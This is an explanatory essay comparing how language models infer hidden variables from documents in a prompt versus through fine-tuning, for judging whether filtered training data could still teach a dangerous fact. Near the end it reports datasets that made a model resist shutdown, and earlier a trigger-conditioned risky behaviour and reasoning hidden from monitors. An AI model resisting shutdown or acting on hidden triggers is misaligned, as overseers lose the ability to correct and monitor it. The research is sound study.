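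Across 234 such processes, the language models' predictions often approached the accuracy of a method that knew the true probabilities, given up to 2,048 symbols. They did best when the process was fairly predictable and its hidden state soon became independent of its starting state. When the process was very random or changed slowly, the models needed more symbols or fell short of that accuracy, but such processes are also harder for an ideal observer to predict.

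The researchers also tried the approach on records of laboratory animals. With more than 1,000 past trials in the prompt, a language model predicted 86.2% of mice's choices between left and right, compared with 82.2% for a model designed by neuroscientists. For rats learning which side was more likely to give a reward, extra trials barely helped the language model, and a specialised model did much better.

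The pattern is similar for simple curves. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew random functions from a known distribution so they could estimate the lowest error any learner could achieve. The language models' errors approached that limit as the number of examples in the prompt grew.

So a prompted model can make nearly full use of hundreds or thousands of observations, at least when its task is to predict the next one. GPT-3.5's flat scores therefore don't show that extra examples in a prompt are generally useless.

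But a model can predict well without representing the latent variable in a form it can state. In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of 12 models, given up to 4,096 symbols, with those of several standard methods. No method matched the models in every case. The researchers felt able to rule out only Baum–Welch, which first estimates the process's hidden probabilities and then uses them to predict. It did well even on short sequences, whereas the language models improved gradually.

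The remaining candidates all predict from patterns in the observed symbols without first estimating those probabilities. If the language models work similarly, they might predict the machine's next letter almost perfectly without being able to say how often it switches. The comparison is indirect, and neither study asked the models this kind of reflection question.

### The missing experiment

To find out how much the number of examples matters, researchers would need to fine-tune and prompt the same model with the same documents, increase the number of documents in steps, and ask both versions for the latent variable at each step. Nobody appears to have done this for the tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of documents that fine-tuning needs, leaving that for future work. Confavreux and colleagues matched the data in their experiments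 with number pairs, but never asked the models to state the rule.

A useful test might range from 10 documents to 3,000 and compare the model's score at each step with an ideal observer's. It should include both reflection and downstream questions, and record the probability of each correct answer as well as the average score, so that researchers could calculate the decoding loss.

Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset gives fewer weight updates per pass through the data. In the Coins task, the researchers updated the weights 6,000 times, using four documents each time. With 200 documents, one pass would give only 50 updates. Matching the original number would take 120 passes, and the model might memorise the individual documents by then. The number of passes would therefore need tuning for each dataset size, as Bornschein and colleagues did in their comparison.

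If fine-tuning still outperformed in-context learning with 200 documents, that would be strong evidence that it makes better use of the same information. If it did better only with thousands, its advantage in *Connecting the Dots* would come largely from taking in more data than a prompt could hold. This would still matter in practice, since training datasets are usually much larger than prompts. For Parity Learning, the second result seems more likely, because GPT-3.5's answers about the variables' values remained uncertain even after training on 32,000 sums.

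## Whether the model may reason before it answers

The ideal observer in these calculations can take any number of steps, but GPT-3.5 had to answer immediately because *Connecting the Dots* did not allow chain of thought for either fine-tuned or prompted models. The paper leaves to future work the question of how well the prompted model would have done if it could reason about the documents first.

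### The case for the ban and the case against it

The study examined what a model can learn and use without writing out its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues worry that such knowledge would be hard to monitor, because it appears neither in any training document nor in the model's output. If a fine-tuned model first wrote out the distances it remembered, an overseer could at least read them.

Not letting the prompted model reason in writing before it answers also supports the paper's argument that GPT-3.5 couldn't have combined remembered distances in a single forward pass. If the prompted model had reasoned in writing and named Paris, we would have learned nothing about what it could do in one pass.

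But the ban on reasoning probably handicapped the prompted model more. The fine-tuned model had gone through thousands of weight updates before answering any questions, and each update could combine a little more of the evidence. The prompted model had to combine all of it while reading the prompt. Someone who puts documents in a prompt to find out what they imply would also normally let the model reason first, as many current models do by default. The ban therefore suits the study's question, but it makes the poor in-context scores weak evidence of what a model can infer from documents in its prompt.

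### Parity on paper and in a single pass

Parity Learning shows the difference most clearly. Suppose there are only three variables, each 0 or 1, and the prompt contains three documents in the style of the task:

- A + A + B + C is odd.
- A + B + B + B + C is even.
- A + B + C + C is odd.

A model that can write could solve this by elimination.

1. Cancel repeated pairs, since adding a variable twice never changes whether a sum is odd. The documents become "B + C is odd", "A + B + C is even" and "A + B is odd".
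2. Add the first two results. B and C now appear twice and cancel, which leaves A. An odd number plus an even one is odd, so A = 1.
3. Put A = 1 into "A + B is odd". B must be 0.
4. Put B = 0 into "B + C is odd". C must be 1.

As a check, the second document gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is even.

Suppose the model needs A to work out B, and B to work out C. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the earlier layers have produced. If the model answers a question about C without writing out its reasoning, it has to complete every step within those layers. Once it has written "A = 1", that result is part of its input, and the model can use all the layers again for the next step. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work indicating that chain of thought lets transformers do computations that have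 to happen in sequence.

The real task has eight variables, so the chain is longer, and at each step the model must also choose which of up to 200 sums to combine. The question comes after the documents, so the model reads them without knowing which variable it must report.

A network could still in principle solve the problem in a single pass by testing all 256 possible assignments in parallel instead of eliminating variables one at a time. But it would have to have learned that procedure, and it's hard to see why training on ordinary text would produce it. The problem is routine when worked out in writing, and a model that can run code could solve it in a few lines of Python. No one seems to have published results for a current reasoning model on these prompts, but it would be surprising if one failed.

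Writing out its reasoning would help a model with the other tasks too. On Functions, it could propose n − 11 and check it against every pair. On Coins, it could keep a tally. On Locations, it could guess Paris and check the listed distances, though only against its rough memory of how far Paris is from each city.

### Studies in which reasoning made induction worse

It would be natural to assume that reasoning always helps a model find a rule. Two studies from 2025 found that it often hurt.

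Zheng and colleagues gave 16 models nine sets of problems, including grid puzzles, lists of numbers and commands in artificial languages. Each problem showed some example input-output pairs and asked for the output for a new input. The models scored an average of 5.1 percentage points higher when they answered immediately than when they reasoned first. On the two sets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as that number rose from 3 to 15.

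To find out why, they had models write something irrelevant before answering, such as Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer, so separating the examples from the answer seems to lower accuracy by itself. But on two datasets, the irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so the models' reasoning must have misled them as well.

Much of the difficulty was in stating the rule. On one set of artificial-language problems, the models gave the right answer after reasoning about 17% of the time, but they both inferred the rule and applied it correctly only about 5% of the time. They often wrote down a wrong rule and still answered correctly. A model's success at continuing a pattern may therefore overstate how well it would do on a reflection question, even when it can reason before answering.

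Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models for the rule itself. The models read records of games that mixed normal rules with invented ones, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one of the invented chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

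However, this compares different models, so it doesn't show how the same model performs with and without reasoning. Two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, but size can't be the whole explanation because OpenAI's o3 was also in the reasoning group. GPT-4o, one of the non-reasoning models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was correct.

Jin and colleagues explain the result by treating reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If e is the error in the belief, then after step k

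e_k = (1 − γα) × e_(k−1) − γε

- α is how relevant the model's latest sub-question is, from 1 (exactly to the point) down to −1 (misleading).
- γ is how far the model moves its belief in response, between 0 and 1.
- ε is random error in its answer to the sub-question.

With γ = 0.5 and no random error, an initial error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1 when α = 1. When α = −0.5, it grows to 10, then 12.5, then about 15.6. Reasoning can therefore move a model further from the hidden rule if it keeps generating the wrong questions.

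They also argue that there is a best length, beyond which more reasoning adds error. The equation alone doesn't produce this, because if γ and the typical values of α and ε stay the same throughout, the expected squared error either keeps falling or keeps rising. For it to fall and then rise, something has to get worse as the reasoning continues, such as the relevance of the sub-questions.

### Newer models and rule-finding games

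The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are more favourable to reasoning. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests 12 models on a guessing game. The player sees three items and must find the hidden category they belong to, which is broader than the items suggest. For example, two kinds of mammal and a bird might suggest "vertebrates" when the category is "animals". The player proposes further sets of three, is told whether each one fits, and names the category once it is confident.

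GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B, both with reasoning, won 75% and 68% of their games, while the best non-reasoning model won 41%. But two small reasoning models won only 12% and 21%, less than any non-reasoning model in the test, so the ability to reason at length doesn't help every model.

The winners tried much more often to disprove their own guesses. A player that suspects "vertebrates" learns nothing new from proposing three more vertebrates, but proposing three insects could show that the category is wider. GPT-5.2-Chat looked for confirmation in about 27% of its tests, compared with 66–82% for the non-reasoning models. A model with a fixed set of documents in its prompt can't request new evidence, but it can search the documents for one that contradicts its guess, which would be hard to do if it had to answer at once.

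### ARC-AGI-2

The biggest improvement has come on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. They treat scores under 5% as noise. At least two people had solved each puzzle.

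OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's statement in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Since o3 was already a reasoning model, permission to reason can't explain the whole rise. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) emphasises systems that propose a solution, check it and revise it. Frieder (2026) describes one in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Several agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model with no internet access. The top score in the previous year's competition was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

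The same approach would work for the Functions task, where a model could write `lambda n: n - 11` and run it on every pair in the prompt. Written notes also help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans, partly in an algebraic notation of its own.

These results also make Zheng and colleagues' findings look dated. In their study, reasoning did the most harm on symbolic puzzles, including some from the original ARC. The best score on that benchmark was around 34% in early 2024, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that leading models now exceed 96%.

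Current models can infer unfamiliar rules from a handful of examples in a prompt. How well this ability carries over to text datasets with hidden variables depends on the dataset. An ARC puzzle gives a few exact examples, and a wrong rule usually fails on at least one of them, whereas a coin's bias shows only across many tosses. ARC puzzles also require no language or knowledge of the world, as Chollet and colleagues point out, but Locations requires a good deal of geography. Producing a correct grid is like giving the correct value of f(50), because neither requires the solver to state the rule.

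Developers may also have tuned their systems to this kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that AI reasoning still depended heavily on how well a model's knowledge covered the task, and warned of new forms of overfitting. That conclusion was about the systems of 2025, but a high score on a well-known puzzle format is still weaker evidence about formats they haven't tuned for. ARC-AGI-2 is good evidence that a reasoning model could now solve Functions from a prompt, reasonable evidence that it could solve Parity Learning, and much weaker evidence about Coins and Locations.

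### Letting the fine-tuned model reason

The ban on reasoning before answering may have hurt the fine-tuned models' performance too. No published version of the five tasks appears to let them reason first, so what follows is a guess.

Reasoning before answering would probably help most on downstream questions. Suppose f(n) = n − 11 and g(n) = 3n + 2, and the question asks for g(f(5)). A model that can write out its steps would write f(5) = −6 and then g(−6) = −16. Each step is the kind of question it trained on, so this might greatly improve on the weak composition scores of fine-tuned GPT-3.5. For the food question, the model could name the city before thinking about what people eat there.

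Reasoning would make success on reflection questions harder to interpret. A model that had never worked out the rule "subtract 11" could still write out its predictions for f(0), f(1) and f(2) as −11, −10 and −9, and read the rule off the list. In the parity task, it could predict the parity of A + A + A + B + B, a sum of the kind it trained on, which equals the value of A. The model would then be doing in-context learning on examples it had supplied itself. By Evans's definition this isn't out-of-context reasoning, because the steps appear in the context window.

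This method would also reproduce any distortion in what the model had learned. For example, a fine-tuned GPT model that had learned a probability of 0.97 for the 80% coin would get about 97 heads if it simulated 100 tosses and counted them. It might then report a bias of 0.97, even though it chose the correct "0.8" when it answered immediately.

Training on thousands of one-value replies could make a model tend to answer immediately even when it is allowed to reason first, so researchers might have to mix in examples of longer answers.

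A full comparison would test both methods with and without reasoning, because each combination measures something different.

| Where the examples are | Model answers at once | Model may reason first |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | What the model learned in training or can infer in one pass | That, plus what it can work out from its own recollections |
| In the prompt | What the model can infer in one pass | What it can work out with the examples in front of it |

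Allowing both models to reason before answering would probably reverse the published result on Parity Learning. The prompted model would have an exact record of the sums and could solve them by a routine method, while the fine-tuned model would have to rely on what it retained from training. The effect on Locations is harder to predict, because reasoning can't supply geographical knowledge that the model lacks.

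## What each way of learning leaves inside the model

A model might answer questions about f correctly because it internally represents something like "subtract 11", or because it has learned many separate patterns that happen to give the right outputs. There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuned models have such a representation on some tasks. The evidence for prompted models is more mixed, and a network can extract a hidden variable from its examples but still use it poorly.

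### Linking a new name to an old concept

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues also announced their study on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI alignment research, where a commenter proposed a simple explanation of the results, using the example of a function that subtracts 176. GPT-4 can discuss "x − 176" when someone types it into the prompt, so the model must be able to represent that function internally. It needn't have seen the function in pretraining, just as it can discuss Gandalf as a Martian pirate without having read about one.

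The commenter pictures a fine-tuned model handling a question about f in three steps:

1. The earliest layers register an input of the form f(…).
2. Slightly later layers enter a state that amounts to "the idea of the function x − 176".
3. The remaining layers make inferences from that idea and produce a suitable output.

On this view, pretraining has already supplied everything except the link from the name f to the idea. At first, f activates a huge number of ideas very weakly and roughly at random. Each update strengthens its link to the idea that improves the predictions. Once f reliably activates that idea, the model can define or invert the function, because it could already do those things with "x − 176".

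Small updates could lead a model to the right function, such as n − 11, even though it never compares two documents directly. An update on the pair (4, −7) could also strengthen the links to −n − 3 and 1 − 2n, which both give −7 for 4. But of these three functions, only n − 11 fits the other pairs, so after thousands of documents its link could be much the strongest.

Treutlein and colleagues similarly speculate in the post that the model might store the hidden value in the embedding of the variable's name, the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network. They add that it can't be quite that simple, because the models recognised a name even when a preceding space changed how it was split into tokens. A link running only from the name to the value also wouldn't explain how the models could pick out the name that matched a given value.

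### Predicting a function and defining it

One of the researchers replied that the commenter's explanation made sense, but that the models were much more reliable at predicting new examples like those in training than at stating or using the hidden variable. This difference counts against the simplest version of the explanation. If one idea produces both the predictions and the definitions, a model that predicts f well should usually define it well too.

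In reply to a question in Treutlein and colleagues' thread, one of the researchers ran a quick check of whether a model's predictions agree with its definitions. For each fine-tuned model and function, the researcher compared the model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range with its score for defining the function. The correlation was about 0.16, so differences in one score account for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

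The researcher also examined one model that had learned the function 1.75x. Its predictions were good for inputs from −100 to 100, the range used in training, but went wrong below −100. When asked for a definition, it gave answers such as 1.5x, 2x and 3.5x. Its predictions fitted the true function much better than they fitted these definitions, so it wasn't consistently applying a wrong rule.

This informal check makes it less likely that a single link accounts for everything the models learned. Some of their skill at prediction may have come from remembered pairs, or from a rough estimate of how large the output should be. But the check doesn't refute the commenter's explanation. A model could have learned the right function and still get 1.75 × (−150) wrong, and the researcher thought many of the errors looked like noise or faulty arithmetic. Other functions may also show a closer connection.

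### Replacing fine-tuning with one vector

Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly when they replaced Gemma's fine-tuning with a single trained vector. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, h. A steering vector v, as researchers call a vector used in this way, changes it to

h′ = h + v

The codename "City 50337" therefore received the same addition in a question about food as in one about its country.

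The researchers first fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA and examined what this added to the model's activity. They compared LoRA's additions at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost all of the additions lay along the same line, so LoRA had in effect learned to add one vector in varying amounts, even though it could have added something different at each token, in up to 64 independent directions.

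When the researchers extracted this vector and used it without LoRA, it reproduced part of the effect. On the function 3n + 2, it matched LoRA in the early layers, but it varied more between runs and generalised less well overall. Vectors trained from scratch worked better, equalling or beating LoRA on the test questions for Functions, Locations and a task in which Gemma learned to make either risky or safe choices.

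This is good evidence for the commenter's explanation. The researchers trained the vector only to improve predictions and did not change the model's weights, so Gemma's ability to answer the test questions must have already been there and only needed to be activated.

Subtracting Gemma's activity for the codename from its activity for "London" gives a vector that works well for steering in early layers. The learned vectors pointed in very different directions from this one, although they should resemble it if training finds Gemma's existing representation of London. Retraining from another random start also produced a different vector. Several vectors can apparently have much the same effect, perhaps because later layers turn them into a similar state. Wang and colleagues offer their own explanation, which is close to the commenter's, only as a "fuzzy hypothesis".

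They also looked for the words most closely associated with the vectors extracted from LoRA. For the model trained to make safe choices, the top ten included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", but also "clarinet". The list for Tokyo included "URI" and "engender", but nothing obviously connected with the city.

Training can also form misleading links between concepts. *Generalization or Hallucination?* studied five language models and found that fine-tuning can associate two concepts whether or not they are causally related. The model generalises correctly if they are and hallucinates if they aren't.

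### A new word in an unchanged model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the embedding idea directly. They added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding, using 2,100 examples. Each example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word named, and an answer. The answers all shared a quality, such as being one sentence long, that the prompts never named. After training, the model could often describe what the word meant.

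To check these descriptions, the researchers put them into new prompts in place of the word. The table shows how far the word and the description each moved Gemma from its normal answers towards the training examples. A score of 100% means the answers matched the examples on average, and higher scores mean they overshot.

| Quality of the answers | New word | Gemma's description of it |
|---|---|---|
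| Long | 36% | 39% |
| Short | 105% | 110% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% |

For most of the words, Gemma's description worked about as well as the word itself. The main exception was the word for frequent use of "like". For that word, Gemma had learned to imitate the examples but couldn't describe the behaviour nearly as well, much like a model that predicts f accurately but defines it badly.

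Some of Gemma's synonyms would have looked wrong to a person. For the word that produced one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A researcher reading a model's answers to reflection questions might therefore reject one that captures part of what the model has learned.

These qualities are easier to infer than the identity of a hidden city, because any one-sentence answer openly shows the quality the model has to learn. The researchers also put ten examples in a prompt. Gemma 3 4B did far worse than it had with the trained word, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well. Gemma's two results are hardly a fair comparison, since training used 2,100 examples, but Gemini's success suggests that ten were enough to reveal most of the qualities.

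### Learning without a name

In the tasks with codenames, the model can simply link what it learns to the codename. Treutlein and colleagues designed the Mixture of Functions task without one because a real hidden structure may have no name. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored low on this task but still beat its baseline, and it could also answer questions about how many functions there were to choose from. Inductive out-of-context reasoning therefore doesn't depend on a name.

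The commenter suggests that the form of the input could have the same effect. A user message containing a number might activate the relevant idea, or the model might activate it for any input. The researchers also think the model probably ties what it has learned to the prompt format.

Wang and colleagues' experiment on risky choices gives this some support. That task has no codename, so they added the vector at the last token before the model's answer, and Gemma could then identify its own tendency to take risks or avoid them. They did not try Mixture of Functions, which is harder because each document uses only one of two functions, and the model has to treat both as possible and infer from the first input-output pair which one applies.

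A single vector can produce behaviour that depends on the input. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Gemma learned to make risky choices only when the prompt contained a trigger. With one fixed vector, it did this almost perfectly on new examples like those in training. But it did worse than the untrained model when asked about the trigger, and training with LoRA failed in the same way.

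For Mixture of Functions, it is unclear what existing idea the training could have linked to. A model can readily talk about "subtract 11", but "one of these two functions, chosen at random for each conversation" is more complicated. GPT-3.5 may have built that idea from simpler ones, or it may have linked the prompt format to both functions without representing the choice between them. Its low scores are consistent with either possibility.

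### Forcing a network to extract the variable

With a prompted model, it is hard to tell whether it infers the hidden variable or just compares the new question with the examples. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, built small transformers to separate the two. They trained them from scratch on many tasks of the form

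y = g(x, z)

Here x is an input, y is the output and z is a latent variable shared by all the examples in one prompt. In the simplest task, g multiplies each number in x by the matching number in z and adds the products. If z is (2, −1) and x is (3, 1), then y is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

A standard transformer reads the examples together with the new input, so it can average the outputs of examples with similar inputs without working out that z is (2, −1). The researchers prevented this by splitting the network in two. The first part read the examples and compressed them into a list of numbers. The second part received this list and the new input but could not see the examples. Because the list was much smaller than the set of examples, the first part had to summarise what the examples had in common.

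Knowing z and g should help most with unfamiliar inputs. Averaging similar examples fails when no example is similar, but z and g are enough to calculate the output for any x. In regression and classification tasks, the researchers therefore tested the network on inputs with three times the usual spread. In visual puzzles and other reasoning tasks, they tested it on new combinations of hidden features that it had seen separately.

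The bottleneck brought no significant benefit. All the networks predicted accurately on familiar kinds of input. When the inputs were spread more widely, they all got much worse at regression, though the standard transformer declined slightly less than the others. On classification and the reasoning tasks, both designs did fairly well and about equally so.

Yet the bottleneck usually did contain z. The researchers could recover it with a simple linear calculation on most tasks, and when they altered the bottleneck to represent a different z, the predictions changed as they should. Training the first part explicitly to report z made almost no difference either, but replacing the second part with the true formula for g greatly improved performance on unfamiliar inputs and effectively solved most of the tasks. The exception was a regression task in which z was the full set of weights of another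 small network, which was probably too much to infer from the examples.

So the networks had inferred the hidden variable but hadn't learned a general enough way to use it, a clear case of decoding loss. The result applies only loosely to language models, because Mittal and colleagues' networks had to learn g from the training tasks alone, while GPT-3.5 had already learned a good deal about what follows from a city being Paris. If the commenter is right, a language model before fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because it can use the idea of Paris but nothing connects that idea to the codename.

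### What prompted language models represent

Prompted language models sometimes represent the hidden variable internally. Hong, Vasudeva and Sharan (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, looked inside models working on tasks that required an intermediate concept and found that the models identified the concept from the examples, then used it in the next step. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, found that the task information they could recover from a prompted model was concentrated in a few directions in its activations.

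*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) is the closest parallel to the steering experiments. It measured how example words from a concept shifted a model's internal activity, and averaged the shifts from five sets of examples. Adding this average back to the model made other words from the concept more likely and unrelated words less likely. A prompt can therefore leave something like a steering vector in the model's activity, at least for concepts that a few words can convey.

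It is harder to get a prompted model to state what it has inferred. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) put 100 or 200 labelled examples in the prompts of four models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each example listed several attributes as low, medium or high, and the hidden rule might be that the second is high and the fifth is low. The researchers made sure that only one rule fit the examples. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the rule wrongly. They tended to include attributes that didn't matter and to allow too many levels for those that did.

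Letting the models reason first didn't reliably help. Fine-tuning them to state rules as well as predict labels helped a lot and didn't make their predictions worse. The training rules all had the form "at least m of these conditions", but the improvement carried over to rules joined by "and" or "or".

Prompted models therefore have trouble stating what they can predict, as Treutlein and colleagues reported for fine-tuned models. Some of this trouble may come from a lack of practice at putting rules into words, and a low score on reflection questions doesn't necessarily mean the model has missed the pattern.

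### Thousands of small steps or a single pass

If the commenter's explanation is right, training has an advantage beyond seeing more documents. It only requires that the idea of Paris make each stated distance more likely, and GPT-3.5 had already learned roughly how far Paris is from other places. Training therefore doesn't require a method for working out a city's location from distances. A prompted model that must answer at once has to find the city that fits all the distances in a single pass, which is much harder than checking whether a given city fits a distance.

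This would explain why GPT-3.5 could learn the city through training and still fail with 200 distances in its prompt. The explanation fits Parity Learning less well. When the hidden city is Paris, a rough guess such as "somewhere in France" already improves the model's predictions, so training can approach the answer gradually. But knowing that A is 1 doesn't help to predict whether A + B + C + D is odd if the other values are unknown. Training might start from sums whose parity depends on only one variable, such as A + A + A + B + B. If the terms are picked at random, about 18% of five-term sums are like this. Once the model had learned a few values from them, other sums would become informative too. This account of how GPT-3.5 learned parity is a guess.

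Wang and colleagues tested the link only after it had formed, so its gradual strengthening over thousands of updates is still conjecture. It is also conjecture that GPT-3.5 failed when prompted because it had only one pass in which to search.

Researchers could test the second claim on Gemma by putting distances in its prompt and measuring its activity at the codename. If the later layers never approached the state that a trained vector produces, the model would have failed to find the city. If they did approach it and Gemma still answered wrongly, its problem would be more like that of Mittal and colleagues' networks, which had the variable but couldn't fully use it.

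## What an in-context test can say about knowledge gained in training

A developer who wants to know what a model would learn from training on a set of documents could put them in a prompt and question the model about them. This takes minutes, while fine-tuning and testing a large model can take days. The quicker test is most tempting in the situation that motivated *Connecting the Dots*, where a developer removes every training document that states a dangerous fact, such as a step in making a pathogen. Hints may survive in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, and the developer wants to know whether a model trained on the remaining documents could still work out the fact.

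### From failure in a prompt to safety in training

If the prompted model can't produce the fact, the developer might reason as follows.

1. With the documents D in its prompt, the model cannot state the hidden value z.
2. What a model cannot infer from D all at once, it cannot infer from D in pieces.
3. So training on D will not teach the model z.

It seems that a model should infer a hidden variable at least as well when all the evidence is in its context as when the evidence is spread across separate training examples.

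If a model extracted all the relevant information from its prompt, failing an in-context test would mean that training on the same documents couldn't teach it the hidden variable either. By the formula from Chlon and Huang, training on documents that fit in the context window can add at most what the model fails to extract from its prompt. But a failed answer doesn't show how much the model missed, and fine-tuning it to find out would require the work that the test was supposed to avoid.

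On Locations and Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 learned through training what it could not infer from a prompt. Failing an in-context test therefore does not show that a model cannot learn the same hidden variable through training.

These cases did not test the premise as stated, because the prompts held far fewer documents than the training sets and the model had to answer at once. But a developer's training data won't fit in a prompt either, so the version of the premise that matters in practice is the looser one, in which the prompt holds less data than the training set. The digit-labelling task of Bornschein and colleagues provides a tighter counterexample. Gemma 2 27B succeeded at it after training on fewer examples than it failed with in its prompt, though it only had to continue the pattern, not state the rule.

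A failed test also shows only that the model did not state z, not that it cannot. With written reasoning, a current model could probably solve the parity problem from its prompt, so the developer would not see a failure and be reassured by it. No one appears to have published a case where a model is given all the documents, reasons about them at length, fails to find z, and then learns it by training on the same documents. A careful in-context test might therefore be much better than the one GPT-3.5 failed, but nobody has measured the difference.

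### From success in a prompt to learning in training

The converse argument is that if a model states z when D is in its prompt, training on D will teach it z. This assumes that a model will also learn from D in pieces whatever it can infer from D all at once.

The reversed celebrity facts are a counterexample to that assumption, since Gemini 1.5 Flash could name the celebrities from its prompt but not after fine-tuning. A model may be able to draw a conclusion even if training doesn't reward it for doing so.

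The converse argument is stronger when z helps to predict every document, as a hidden city does. Even then, the training method can make it fail. Gemma 3 12B didn't learn functions such as 3n + 2 when trained with LoRA on all its layers. The researchers didn't test Gemma with the pairs in its prompt, but it would be surprising if a model of that size couldn't recognise 3n + 2 from a few of them. If it can, an in-context test would have wrongly suggested that the all-layer training would work.

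### The four possible outcomes

| | Learned through training | Not learned through training |
|---|---|---|
| **Inferred in the prompt** | Simple functions (GPT-3.5) | Reversed celebrity facts (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| **Not inferred in the prompt** | Parity values and hidden cities (GPT-3.5) | Held-out categories (Gemini 1.5 Flash), fair and biased coins (GPT-3.5) |

For the simple functions, the held-out categories and the coins, an in-context test correctly predicts what a model can infer from training. The test underestimates this ability for parity and the hidden cities, and overestimates it for the celebrities.

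Some of these placements are approximate, because GPT-3.5 learned some simple functions much better than others, and some prompts may have left out the one fact that the documents gave about a held-out category.

A case's place in the table can also change with the model or the method. Fine-tuning GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 would move the coins to the left-hand column, and letting the model reason would probably move parity to the top row. The table therefore describes particular experiments, and its entries may not hold for a new model.

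### What each mistake would cost

For the developer filtering out a dangerous fact, false reassurance is usually the worse mistake, because the hints stay in the training data and the model may learn the fact without anyone noticing. If the developer publishes the weights before anyone finds out, it cannot take them back.

A false alarm leads the developer to remove documents that would have done no harm in training. If those are ordinary laboratory protocols, the model may become less useful to biologists, and experts may spend weeks reviewing material that didn't need it. Even so, the developer would want to know that the model can work out the fact when the documents are in its prompt, because anyone with the documents and the model could use them to get the fact. Removing the documents from the training data won't prevent that.

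The weight a passed test deserves depends on how often the test misses dangerous documents. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 sets of documents would teach a model something dangerous, and that the in-context test catches half of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. Then 892 sets pass, including 10 dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the chance that a set is dangerous from 2% to about 1.1%. If the test instead catches 90% of the dangerous sets, it misses two, and the chance after a pass is about 0.2%.

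Now suppose that keeping a dangerous set costs 200 times as much as removing a harmless one. Removal is then worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 0.5%. With the weaker test the developer should remove even the sets that pass, so there was no point in running it. With the stronger test, a pass is a good reason to keep the documents. (All these numbers are invented.)

The published counterexamples refute the rule that failure in a prompt guarantees failure in training, but they can't be used to estimate how often the rule fails. Treutlein and colleagues chose their tasks to show that training can reveal hidden values, so the three clear failures of prompting in five tasks are not a representative sample. A useful error rate would require a prompt result and a training result for each dataset in a large, varied collection, chosen without regard to those results.

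### Forecasts from reading the data

No one seems to have built that collection for hidden facts. The closest work is on forecasting how training will change a model's behaviour, such as whether it will flatter users more. In several of these studies, researchers put some of the training data in a language model's prompt and ask it to predict the effect of training, rather than to state a hidden value.

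In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model in ways few readers would expect. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress responds to criticism with repeated apologies. An automated search produced candidate datasets of about 150 examples each. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on each candidate and kept those that produced one of eight target behaviours.

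They then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them which of the eight behaviours each one caused. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

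These scores make the forecasters look better than they were. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human experts. In naming the behaviour that a dataset was built to produce, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the participants 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The model did far better than chance even though the search had favoured datasets that fool AI readers. Because of that selection, its error rate here doesn't show how often it would be wrong about ordinary data.

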